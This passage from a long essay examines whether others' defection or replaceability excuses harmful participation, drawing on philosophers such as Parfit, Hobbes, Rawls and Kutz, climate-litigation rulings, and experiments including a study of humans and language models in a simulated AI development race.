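When sales hardly vary, they almost never reach a threshold, and Budolfson is right that one purchase has almost no expected effect. When sales vary a lot, Kagan's answer of about one chicken is right. If average sales were exactly at a threshold, a standard deviation of 100 would raise the expected effect to about four chickens. So a long supply chain is not enough to show a purchase is harmless. The shopper also needs reason to think the nearest threshold is far away, and few shoppers have one.

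Some harms seem to have no threshold. In Nefsky's version of another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each turn a dial by one notch, increasing an electric current through a victim. The victim cannot feel the difference between one notch and the next, but is in agony at the thousandth. Kagan says that a case like this would need a more complicated answer than the butcher's, because no single turn would have even a small chance of causing noticeable harm. But he argues that such cases do not really exist, because some turn of the dial must change how the pain feels to the victim. There is then a threshold, and the expected-effect argument applies.

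Glover answers by dividing the total harm among those who cause it. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits then develop moral scruples, and the next week each takes only one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm rather than none.

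Parfit also gives a logical argument. If no turn of the dial makes the pain worse, each setting is no worse than the one before it, up to the thousandth. If "no worse than" carries over from step to step, the agony at the end is no worse than the painless start. One of these assumptions must be false, and Parfit thinks it is the first, because pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Because many people find that hard to believe, he prefers to base his case on what the torturers do together.

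Most races are easier to assess than the dial, because each participant adds to the chance of a disaster that everyone would notice. In the two-developer race, a developer with a fast rival raised that chance from 9% to 10% by speeding up. The outcome would probably have been the same whatever the developer did, but its choice still made a difference, because adding one percentage point to the chance of a very large loss creates a large expected loss, especially when the loss falls on millions of people outside the race.

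### "It does no harm" and "it does good"

People use the replaceability argument to support two claims. The weaker claim is that taking part does no harm because someone else would do the same thing. The stronger claim is that taking part does good because the replacement would be worse.

To show that an act does no harm, a person needs evidence that refusing would change almost nothing. The best evidence is a record of what happened when others refused: whether employers filled the vacancies quickly, whether output fell, and where the replacements came from. For a seller, the best evidence is how much competitors expanded the last time a supplier withdrew. The claim is more plausible when there are many equally qualified applicants than when skilled people are scarce. A rival's general enthusiasm is weak evidence, because it does not indicate how much the rival would do, or how soon.

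Even when good evidence supports it, the modest claim removes only one objection. If George's work would do no additional harm, he still needs a reason to do it, such as supporting his family. He also has to answer Williams's objection that he is responsible for his own acts in a way that he isn't responsible for other people's.

The ambitious claim would give George a positive reason to take the job, perhaps even a duty, so it needs more evidence. He would have to know something about the person who would take the job instead, and have good grounds for thinking that he could keep the research slow without being fired. In the earlier example, accepting was better only if a replacement who would do 120 units of harm was at least 86% likely. If the replacement would do only 110, the probability would have to be at least about 94%.

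Oskar Schindler is MacAskill's strongest example. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. He did a great deal of good, and it did not depend on a guess about a rival's character. Most people who say they are better than their replacement have much weaker evidence, and the replacement may also believe they are the better one, as the two players did when each claimed a saviour premium.

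The two claims also conflict, because someone who says the work will turn out the same whoever does it can't also say it matters that a responsible person does it. If George takes the job because he would do less damage, he should decide in advance what would count as failure, such as the research moving as fast under him as under his predecessor, and leave if that happens.

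## Whether others' non-compliance cancels a duty

A developer may have duties that do not depend on what its refusal would change. It may have promised its rival to go slowly, and it may have a duty to the people who live nearby not to endanger them. Whether the rival's misconduct releases the developer from either duty depends on how the duty arose and to whom the developer owes it.

### Hobbes on going first

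In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines people without a government, who must each judge for themselves what their safety requires. He argues that if two of them make a covenant that both are to carry out later, any reasonable suspicion makes it void. Words alone do not restrain ambition or greed, so whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and "does but betray himself to his enemy". A government strong enough to punish the second party removes this fear, and therefore the excuse for not performing.

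For Hobbes, suspicion excuses a party from performing only if it comes from something that happened after the agreement, such as a new sign that the other party does not mean to perform. A fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot later excuse them from performing. So a developer that signed a safety pact with a rival it already thought ruthless could not cite that ruthlessness as its reason for leaving. In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he gives the same answer to people who think they need not keep agreements with heretics or habitual promise-breakers.

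A party also cannot use the excuse once its partner has performed. Hobbes considers a "fool" who asks why he should not break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him, especially if the gain would put him beyond retaliation. Hobbes replies that nobody in such a world survives without allies, and that a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can keep them only if they misjudge him, which he cannot sensibly count on. This reply is weak against someone who expects to need no allies afterwards, such as a racer one win away from a decisive advantage. Hobbes can answer him only that nobody can ever reasonably expect such a success, and that it teaches others to try the same.

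Hobbes generalises the point to the laws of nature, his rules of reason for staying alive, which include seeking peace and keeping covenants. These laws always bind *in foro interno* (in conscience), so people must want everyone to follow them. They bind *in foro externo* (in outward action) only where following them is safe, because a person who keeps every promise where nobody else does becomes prey to others. But someone who has enough security that others will follow the laws, and still breaks them, is seeking war. Hobbes's reasonable person is therefore in an assurance game and cooperates when sufficiently assured that others will too.

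Hobbes describes the inner duty as an "unfeigned and constant endeavour", so a government that cannot safely disarm alone must at least try to make disarmament safe, for example by offering inspections. A government that says it is too insecure to disarm but turns inspectors away has failed in the inner duty too.

Hobbes's theory offers much less protection to people outside the bargain. He defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so only a party to the covenant can suffer it. If a servant ignores his master's order to give money to a stranger, the stranger loses the money, but the injustice is to the master. By the same reasoning, two racing states would do no injustice to a third by devastating it if it had made no agreement with them. Most people believe we owe it to strangers not to kill them, even without a contract. Anyone who believes this cannot simply borrow Hobbes's excuse, because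 he designed it for what the parties to a bargain owe each other.

### Fair play and assurance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls develops an idea of H. L. A. Hart's, arguing that fairness requires people who have willingly accepted the benefits of a just cooperative scheme to do their part in it. Otherwise they profit from other people's restraint without showing any themselves. This duty of fair play therefore doesn't apply where nobody else is showing restraint. But if one of twenty participants defects, the duty still binds the rest, because each of them benefits from the restraint of eighteen others.

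Robert Nozick objected that people can't create obligations for us just by giving us benefits. In his example, 364 neighbours each spend a day running a public address system. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, and now it is your turn. Nozick thinks you need not give up your day. Rawls's requirement of willing acceptance partly meets the objection, but it also weakens the duty in a race. A firm can't decline the safety that a rival's caution gives it, so it may owe the rival nothing in fairness until it joins an agreement.

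Rawls also took up a distinction that the economist Amartya Sen drew in 1967. In an isolation problem, each person does better by not contributing even if everyone else contributes, which is the many-player prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, each person is glad to contribute if confident that the others will. Isolation problems call for enforcement, while assurance problems may need only good information. But even people with a sense of justice do their share only when they believe that enough others will do theirs, and Rawls thought this belief normally requires an enforced public rule, so penalties can be useful even in a group where nobody wants to cheat.

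A sense of fair play can turn the first problem into the second, as in the earlier example where discomfort at betraying a partner lowered T from 5 to 2. That player should cooperate only if the other is more than 50% likely to. Fair play lowers the payoff from exploiting a cooperator but doesn't change the payoffs against a defector. So if fair play is someone's only reason for restraint, "they are defecting" is a sincere and sufficient reason to stop cooperating.

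### Doing one's share and doing no harm

Many duties are not exchanges, and others' default affects them differently.

| Duty | What changes if others default |
|---|---|
| To keep a mutual promise | The injured party no longer owes performance to the defaulter |
| To play fair in a joint scheme | The duty lapses once too few people take part for anyone to be exploited |
| To help share the cost of aid | On Murphy's view, one still owes the original share and no more |
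| Not to harm third parties | Nothing, unless the default changes what the act does to them |

The third row comes from the philosopher Liam Murphy, who asks in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) how much people must give when others give nothing. If ten equally rich people could relieve a famine for £1,000 in total, each should pay £100. If five refuse, someone who looks only at consequences may say the other five should pay £200 each. Murphy thinks this is unfair, because the five would be doing the shirkers' share as well as their own. He argues that no one has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied.

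Critics of Murphy's rule imagine two children drowning in a pond with two adults nearby. One adult walks off, and the other pulls out one child. Under the rule, the rescuer has arguably done a full share and may leave the second child to drown, which almost nobody accepts. Murphy's defenders can reply that our horror is at the character of someone who could stop there. I doubt this is enough, because the second child seems to have a claim to rescue that does not depend on how the adults divide the work. The rule is more convincing when helping requires a large sacrifice and the need never ends.

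Even if Murphy is right, his rule does little to excuse a racer who defects. It limits what people owe to their fair share, but they still owe that share. His complaint also has less force against duties not to harm. The remaining donors face a bigger bill when others refuse to give, but a sober driver has no extra work to do when others drive drunk.

A race complicates this, because a developer can lose more by staying careful when its rival does not. In the two-developer race with C at 1, a careful developer gives up 0.22 if its rival is careful and 0.34 if its rival is fast. Most people think that even a duty not to endanger others gives way if keeping it requires a large enough sacrifice, so the increase could matter. But the developer's excuse would then be the size of its loss, which it would have to state and defend. The rival's misconduct would only help to explain that loss. Nor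 does the loss always increase when the other player defects. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gives up 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 1 by cooperating with a defector.

Some harms also arise only from the combined total of what many parties do, and in those cases a duty not to harm begins to look like a duty to share a burden. For example, a river might safely absorb 100 units of waste from ten factories that each discharge 10. If one factory raises its discharge to 30, the river becomes poisonous unless the other nine cut theirs to about 7.8. Murphy's reasoning suggests that the nine may stay at 10, while the people who drink the water could reasonably ask them to cut further. Under either view, the nine may not go up to 30 as well, and the first factory's increase has, if anything, made their duty stricter.

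### Taking part in what would happen anyway

If the river is already lethal, one more discharge may not harm anyone further. Someone who thinks the discharge is still wrong needs an account of complicity, or responsibility for a wrong that others also commit.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), drops the requirement that a person must make a difference to a harm to be accountable for it. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and any one crew could have stayed at home without noticeably changing the result. Kutz argues that each airman is accountable for what they did together because each intended to do his part in it. The theory fits an engineer who joins a weapons laboratory knowing what it makes. It fits two rival laboratories less well, because neither intends to contribute to a joint project and each would like the other to fail. It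 also seems to imply that a participant whose work was useless is accountable for the same harm as one whose work was vital, though Kutz can still allow for different degrees of blame.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin keep a weak causal requirement. An act can count as a contribution if it would have been essential in some reasonably likely course of events, even if it proved unnecessary. They grade complicity by how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the contributor acts, how much the act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A supplier who reluctantly sells one replaceable part is therefore less complicit than an enthusiastic designer. However, these factors have no common unit, so two honest judges could rank the same people differently.

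Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity can be right on balance. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, knowing that some of the food would sustain the killers. An agency could have been right to stay and still have been answerable for helping them.

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) argue in *You Just Didn't Care Enough* that blame for an outcome rests on a lack of care that helped cause it. In one case, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window out of spite, while Billy stands by to throw a stone if she doesn't, so the window would have broken anyway. They count Suzy's ill will as a cause because a real process connects it to the broken glass, and because it made the breakage more secure. Both Suzy and Billy would have had to care more for the window to survive, whereas if Suzy had cared enough, only Billy would have had to change.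 Billy is not to blame for the broken window because no process connects his ill will to it.

Parfit's appeal to groups doesn't cover George the chemist, because the person who would replace him, like Billy, never acts. Gunnemyr and Touborg's account does cover his case. On their view, someone who did George's job without caring about its victims could still be to blame for the harm.

Their second case is closer to a race. Ann, Beth and Claire paint their boats with a cheap paint that is killing a lake. The lake would survive if any two of them switched to a safer paint, but none cares enough to do so, and it dies. Ann says that since the other two did not care, her lack of care made no difference. Gunnemyr and Touborg reject this defence for two reasons. First, Beth and Claire can say the same, and if all three are right, nobody's indifference caused the lake's death, which is absurd. Second,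 the three defences are inconsistent with each other, because Ann treats her own attitude as something that could have been different and Beth's as fixed, while Beth does the reverse.

The defence works when no one could have prevented the harm by behaving better. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Suzy spitefully diverts it onto another track that leads to the same five. She is not to blame for their deaths, though she may be to blame for other things.

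The account concerns blame, so it doesn't settle what Ann should have done. Each owner in the example believes that her own switch might be enough to save the lake. But if Ann had cared a great deal, and had kept the cheap paint only because she had good evidence that the others would never switch, her choice would not have come from a lack of care. On this account, then, a reluctant racer with good evidence about its rivals may be excusable, but a racer that would have raced anyway and cites its rivals afterwards is blameworthy.

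### "Someone else would supply it" in court

Judges have had to decide how much weight this excuse deserves, mostly in cases about climate change. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that Dutch cuts would let other European countries emit more under the shared emissions trading system, and that companies might move abroad. The appeal court had replied that nobody could assume other countries would do less, since several were well ahead of the Netherlands, and that the government had not shown that companies would leave.

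The Dutch Supreme Court held that each country must do "its part", much as each state that pollutes a shared river answers for its own discharge. It refused to accept other countries' non-compliance as a defence, because that would let any country escape its duty by pointing at the others, and ruling the defence out gives the best chance that all will contribute. The court added that no cut in emissions is negligible, because every cut leaves more of the world's limited carbon budget.

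The argument about the carbon budget would fail if other countries emitted an extra tonne for every tonne the Dutch saved. The argument about escaping responsibility would still hold, because it concerns what happens when a court accepts the same excuse from everyone. The judges required only the Netherlands' minimum fair share, so it did not have to make up for other countries' failures.

Earlier that year, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission for a coal mine at Rocky Hill. The company, Gloucester Resources, argued that if Australia did not supply the steelmaking coal, investors would open mines in India or Indonesia instead. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no evidence that they would. He reasoned that other governments might follow Australia's lead, and that whether new mines could replace the coal depended on prices and supplies that the company had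 not analysed. He cited a 2017 ruling in which an American appeals court called it irrational to assume that other sources would fully replace lost supply, because that contradicts basic supply and demand.

Preston also objected on logical grounds that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable just because some hypothetical, uncertain project might cause the same impact elsewhere. This is a claim about responsibility and would apply even if substitution were quite likely.

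His treatment of the evidence is less consistent. To show that production would not move abroad, he accepted that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. But if they met all of it, refusing Rocky Hill would save little or no carbon, and he also found that refusal would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. This inconsistency did not affect the outcome, because he would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social effects alone.

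The ruling broke with earlier decisions. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* lists eight disputes between 2005 and 2018 in which Australian courts or the federal government accepted some version of the argument, which it calls the drug dealer's defence. Later in 2019, the state's planning commission also rejected the argument when it refused another large mine, at Bylong.

The Land Court of Queensland followed with *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022). The company claimed that its mine would add nothing to emissions because another mine would otherwise supply the coal. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic legal victory against Waratah Coal*, the court's president, Fleur Kingham, rejected this and noted that long-term demand for power-station coal was set to decline. Earlier Queensland rulings were an obstacle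 to considering emissions from burning the coal at all, but Carter Newell's *Queensland Land Court Considers Scope 3 Emissions and Human Rights Impacts* reports that she found their reasoning flawed.

In 2024, Britain's Supreme Court ruled in *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council* on an oil site whose environmental assessment had left out the emissions from burning the oil. The judges cited United Nations research for the view that leaving oil in the ground in one place does not lead to a corresponding increase in production elsewhere. The elasticity formula likewise predicts only partial replacement. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council judgment handed down*, the majority also held that the emissions were entirely within the operators' control, since they could choose not to extract the oil.

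The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) issued the main ruling since then to accept the substitution argument. In 2021 a lower court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers' use of its fuels, by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. The appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but found no sound basis for a particular percentage. They also asked whether the order would achieve anything. About two thirds of the customer emissions Shell reported came from oil and gas that other companies produced and it resold, so it could comply by reselling less.

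Shell's expert pointed to the 2001 collapse of Enron, a major energy trader. It disturbed the oil market for only a few months before other traders took over. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that had sued, replied that Shell does more than buy and sell, because it also has its own tankers, refineries and storage. As HFW's *Milieudefensie v Shell* explains, the judges concluded that the fuel would still reach its users through another intermediary, so nobody had shown that the order would reduce emissions.

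A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2024) objected that this revived an argument the same court had rejected in the Urgenda case. The criticism is partly fair, but the cases differ. The Dutch government offered no proof that companies would leave, while Shell offered evidence about how quickly traders replace one another. A middleman is also much easier to replace than an oilfield. And the judges used substitution to decide whether an order would help, without denying that Shell had a duty.

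The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026. Setzer and Merner (2026) expect a ruling in early 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts one in the second or third quarter. Setzer and Merner studied twelve such corporate cases and describe the reception of the substitution defence as mixed.

### A race that endangers outsiders

This version of the two-developer case adds a city of a million people who have no part in the race and would all die in a disaster. Row and Column have promised each other to be careful, but Column then openly speeds up.

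Row no longer owes Column its restraint. Column's breach is the kind of new fact that Hobbes requires, and since Column is not holding back, Row would not be exploiting it by doing the same. But Hobbes recognises only two ways out of a covenant, performance and forgiveness. Only the person who holds a claim can forgive it, so Column cannot forgive Row on behalf of the city. The residents never made their safety conditional on Column's conduct, so Column's breach does not change their claim against Row.

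Row's choice still affects them. With the original numbers, Row adds one percentage point of risk by speeding up, which means 10,000 expected deaths. If Row's speed made no difference to the danger, as when two firms are level and one will race forever, the city would lose nothing if Row sped up. The remaining objection would be complicity, which is weaker, and protecting Row's own people might outweigh it.

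Row's best reply is that racing is the lesser evil for the city. Suppose Row is the safer developer, so that racing would lead to disaster in 5% of Row's wins and 20% of Column's. If Row stays careful, Column wins nine times in ten and the city faces an 18% risk. If Row races, each wins half the time and the risk falls to 12.5%, which means 55,000 fewer expected deaths. Philosophers who believe in strict duties not to harm usually allow exceptions only to prevent a much greater harm, partly because the person harmed is often not among those saved. Here, Row's racing lowers the overall risk to everyone it endangers, so every resident has reason to want Row to race.

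The reply is sound if its numbers are correct. For racing to help, Row's risk must be less than 80% of Column's. If Row's risk were really 17%, racing would raise the city's risk from 18% to 18.5%. As with the saviour premium, Column may have made the same calculation in its own favour. Hobbes says "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", which is a good reason to let someone else check both estimates.

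Row must also be right that Column would not become careful if Row did. If there is more than about a 31% chance that it would, staying careful is safer for the city. Row may have a better option than racing. If it stayed careful and gave Column safety methods that cut Column's risk from 20% to 13%, the city's risk would be 11.7%, lower than if Row had raced.

The justification also ends when the conditions that produced it end. If Column later becomes careful again and Row keeps racing, Row exposes the city to a 4.5% risk that would otherwise be zero.

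## How people behave when they expect others to defect

To test how much the other side's defection matters to people who defect, experimenters can tell some players that their counterpart has defected and others that theirs has cooperated, then compare what the two groups do.

### Learning the other player's move

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported the best-known test in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants played a series of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants sometimes learned that they had been randomly placed in a "bonus group" and saw the opponent's move before choosing their own. Pothos, Perry and colleagues give the rates of defection in *Understanding cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2011).

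| What the player knew | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% | 97% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% | 84% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 63% |

People defected 97% of the time when the other player had defected, but they also usually defected when the other player had cooperated. If we treat these rates as shares of people, at most 16 of every 100 people defected against a defector but would have cooperated with a cooperator. At least 81 would have defected either way, although all 97 who defected against a defector could truthfully have said that the other player had defected first.

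The 37% cooperation rate in the third row is puzzling. The other player must have either cooperated or defected, so if 3% of people cooperate in one case and 16% in the other, it seems that between 3% and 16% should cooperate when they don't know which case they are in. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. Psychologists call this result the disjunction effect.

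*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) questions a step in this reasoning. Modellers have often treated players who were told that the other had defected as equivalent to uninformed players who expected the other to defect. The two groups may behave differently, because someone who only expects a defection can still hope to be wrong or feel that cooperating is worth a try. If so, the 37% need not be a mistake in reasoning, and the 3% is a poor guide to what people do when they expect defection but don't know of it.

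Another explanation is that uninformed players take their own choice as a sign of what the other will choose, as Hofstadter thought they should. An experiment by Pothos and colleagues offers a way to check this, although they designed it to test whether people lean towards cooperation. They recruited 113 students at Swansea University, excluded three with unusual results, and had 50 play prisoner's dilemmas for imaginary money. The other 60 played a card game with the same payoffs, in which a card from a deck replaced the other player's move, so a player's choice was no evidence about the card. The disjunction effect was about the same size in both versions.

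However, that effect was far weaker than Shafir and Tversky's. On average, students who weren't told the other's choice defected about as often as those told the other had cooperated, and only those told of a defection defected more. The effect also tended to be smaller when defecting paid more, though this difference was not statistically significant. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect when she asked players what they expected the other to do instead of telling them what the other had done. It appeared in the original dilemma, in a version with unequal payoffs and in a game that was not a dilemma.

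So the 37% is an unreliable estimate of how many people cooperate when they are unsure. The finding that very few cooperate with a known defector is better supported, but self-interest alone would predict it.

### People who cooperate if others do

When players move in turn, the second mover responds to a real choice that affects them both, rather than to information from the experimenter. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran such games in Britain and the United States, varying the payoffs and the number of repetitions and comparing men with women. The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else they studied. They took this as evidence that people cooperate to return a favour rather than out of unconditional altruism. But cooperation declined as players repeated the game, and players were less willing to return a favour when it cost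 them more.

The percentage of people who cooperate in one dilemma does not carry over to another with different payoffs. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was not fully understood how payoffs affect cooperation, and they ran three experiments with 1,993 participants to learn more.

Groups show the same conditional pattern. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens. Every token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each student therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. Students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by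 the others, and for one randomly chosen member of each group, the table determined the real contribution.

About half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About a third gave nothing whatever the others did. Thöni and Volk (2018) later compared 17 experiments of this kind and found a similar share of conditional cooperators in each, although the payoffs and group sizes differed.

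The table distinguishes conditional cooperators, who would contribute if the others did, from people who never would. An observer could not tell them apart in a group where nobody contributes. For conditional cooperators, the game is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

A few committed free riders can also make conditional cooperators behave like them. Suppose two members of a group of four never contribute, and the other two match the other three members' average contribution from the previous round. If these two each give 20 tokens in the first round, they each give 6.7 in the second, 2.2 in the third and 0.7 in the fourth. All four members can soon say that the others are giving almost nothing, but only two of them would have kept giving if the others had.

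### When somebody else would do it

In the games above, a player who defects harms the other player. The excuse "if I don't, someone else will" usually concerns harm to a third party, and economists have studied it by offering people money to let an animal die.

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave participants a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. When people decided alone, about 46% took the money and the mouse died. Other participants bargained in a market over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they made a deal. In a market with several buyers and sellers, about 76% of sellers were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

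Boing Boing's *How markets allow people to violate their moral codes* (2013) quotes Szech on why this might happen. Traders can share the guilt, they focus on competition and profit, and they see others violating the same norm. They can also tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. The experiment did not separate these influences, so it doesn't show how much the last one contributes.

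Falk and Szech's conclusion that markets weaken people's scruples is in doubt. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the experiment and found the same difference between individuals and markets. But Falk and Szech had compared people who decided once with traders who decided repeatedly. When Bartling and colleagues let both groups decide repeatedly, the difference disappeared. They concluded that repetition, not the market, had weakened people's scruples.

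In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested more directly the excuse that one's own refusal would change nothing. They put people in groups of eight and let each person take money or refuse it. If even one member took the money, eight mice died. More people took the money in these groups than when each decided alone about a single mouse. The same thing happened in a second experiment about donations to charity. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the difference.

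Those who expected to make little difference had reason to. When deciding alone, 46% of people took the money. If each of the other seven group members is equally likely to take it, the chance that all seven refuse is only about 1.4%. Taking the money then kills about 0.11 mice on average, compared with one mouse when a person decides alone. Someone who judges acts only by their expected effects should therefore object much less to taking the money in a group. The experiment shows that people respond to being one of several possible causes, but not whether they are excusing greed or sincerely weighing the consequences.

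Social norms give a better test, because a norm against an act does not change whether someone else will do it. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments in which a competitor might take a profitable deal if a participant refused it on ethical grounds. An earlier version of the paper (2017) reported that when no social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. When such a norm existed, they did not use this excuse.

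If that pattern is real, people do more than calculate what their refusal would change. They accept "someone else will" as a reason when opinion about the act is unsettled, but not when everyone already considers it wrong. The published version makes a much weaker claim, that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The effect of norms is therefore better treated as a promising hypothesis than as an established fact.

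The kind of market may matter too. The abstract of *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a 2024 experiment, cites work by Ziegler and colleagues in which this excuse accounted for a complete erosion of moral standards in markets where people can trade many units. This does not contradict Bartling and colleagues, who re-examined markets where each person trades a single unit. When traders can handle many units, others can easily make the trades that a scrupulous trader refuses, so the excuse is more often true.

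### A race in the laboratory

Until recently, almost nobody had tested these ideas in a race where speed adds to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, giving an expected length of nine rounds.

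Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. The winner, or each player in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but the loser did not. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players also earned a few points each round. In the notation used earlier, T was 2.4, P was 2, R was 1 and S was 0.6, so a single round was a deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual defection. The race as a whole adds a final prize and the risk of losing it. Over a race of average length, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68, minus the share they expect to lose to the risk. If the maximum risk is above about 13%, the race is therefore a social dilemma,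 because mutual safety is better for both players even though unsafe development earns more in every round.

The table shows the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, and the share of choices from the second round on that were unsafe.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game between constant players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
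| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the groups faced a risk in that range. But real players could vary their choices from round to round, which restored the temptation to be unsafe. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, making that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

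Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected less unsafe development at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they chose unsafe development, but found no significant effect. They added the group with a 10% maximum risk after the first results came in. Its higher rate of unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

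The results behind the study's title come from exploratory analyses. The strongest is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had. In a simple version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. In that type of analysis, the association was about half as strong as in the comparable main analysis and just missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

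The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, players a full step ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing unsafe development. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. But after a player's own unsafe choice, those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

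Fear may not explain why every player who fell behind then sped up. Some may have been trying to catch up, but others may have given up on winning and wanted the extra points. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who had given up could choose unsafe development in every remaining round and earn 1.4 more points each time at no risk.

Refusing to compete could be the best reply to a reckless rival. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival is always unsafe, a player who is also always unsafe averages 6.8 points. A player who starts with one safe round and then copies the rival averages 16.6. This player stays half a step behind, never winning and never risking a setback. Staying behind would protect a real developer less, because a rival's disaster may harm it too.

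Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which simple strategies that earn more spread through a population. It reproduces the general pattern of the results, but only when the simulated players choose with a lot of randomness. When success is rewarded more strongly, the model predicts unsafe development in 99% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's choices varied far less with the level of risk.

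### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared 420 sequences of choices made by language models in the same race with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the models ranged from far more cautious than people to far more reckless.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
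| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but its choices depended on different cues. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of people's next choice, and it hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People's choices also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, human sequences appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

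Claude Opus 5's results also show how easily an observer can mistake parallel behaviour for retaliation. When it played against a copy of itself, both copies acted unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. They moved together because they faced the same risk, without either responding to the other, yet each one's choices seemed to depend heavily on what its rival had just done. Two companies that speed up together after a change in the market could give the same false impression.

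These results do not show that the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules, it recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model that it was a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in such a race may therefore reflect its instructions more than any settled attitude to rivals.

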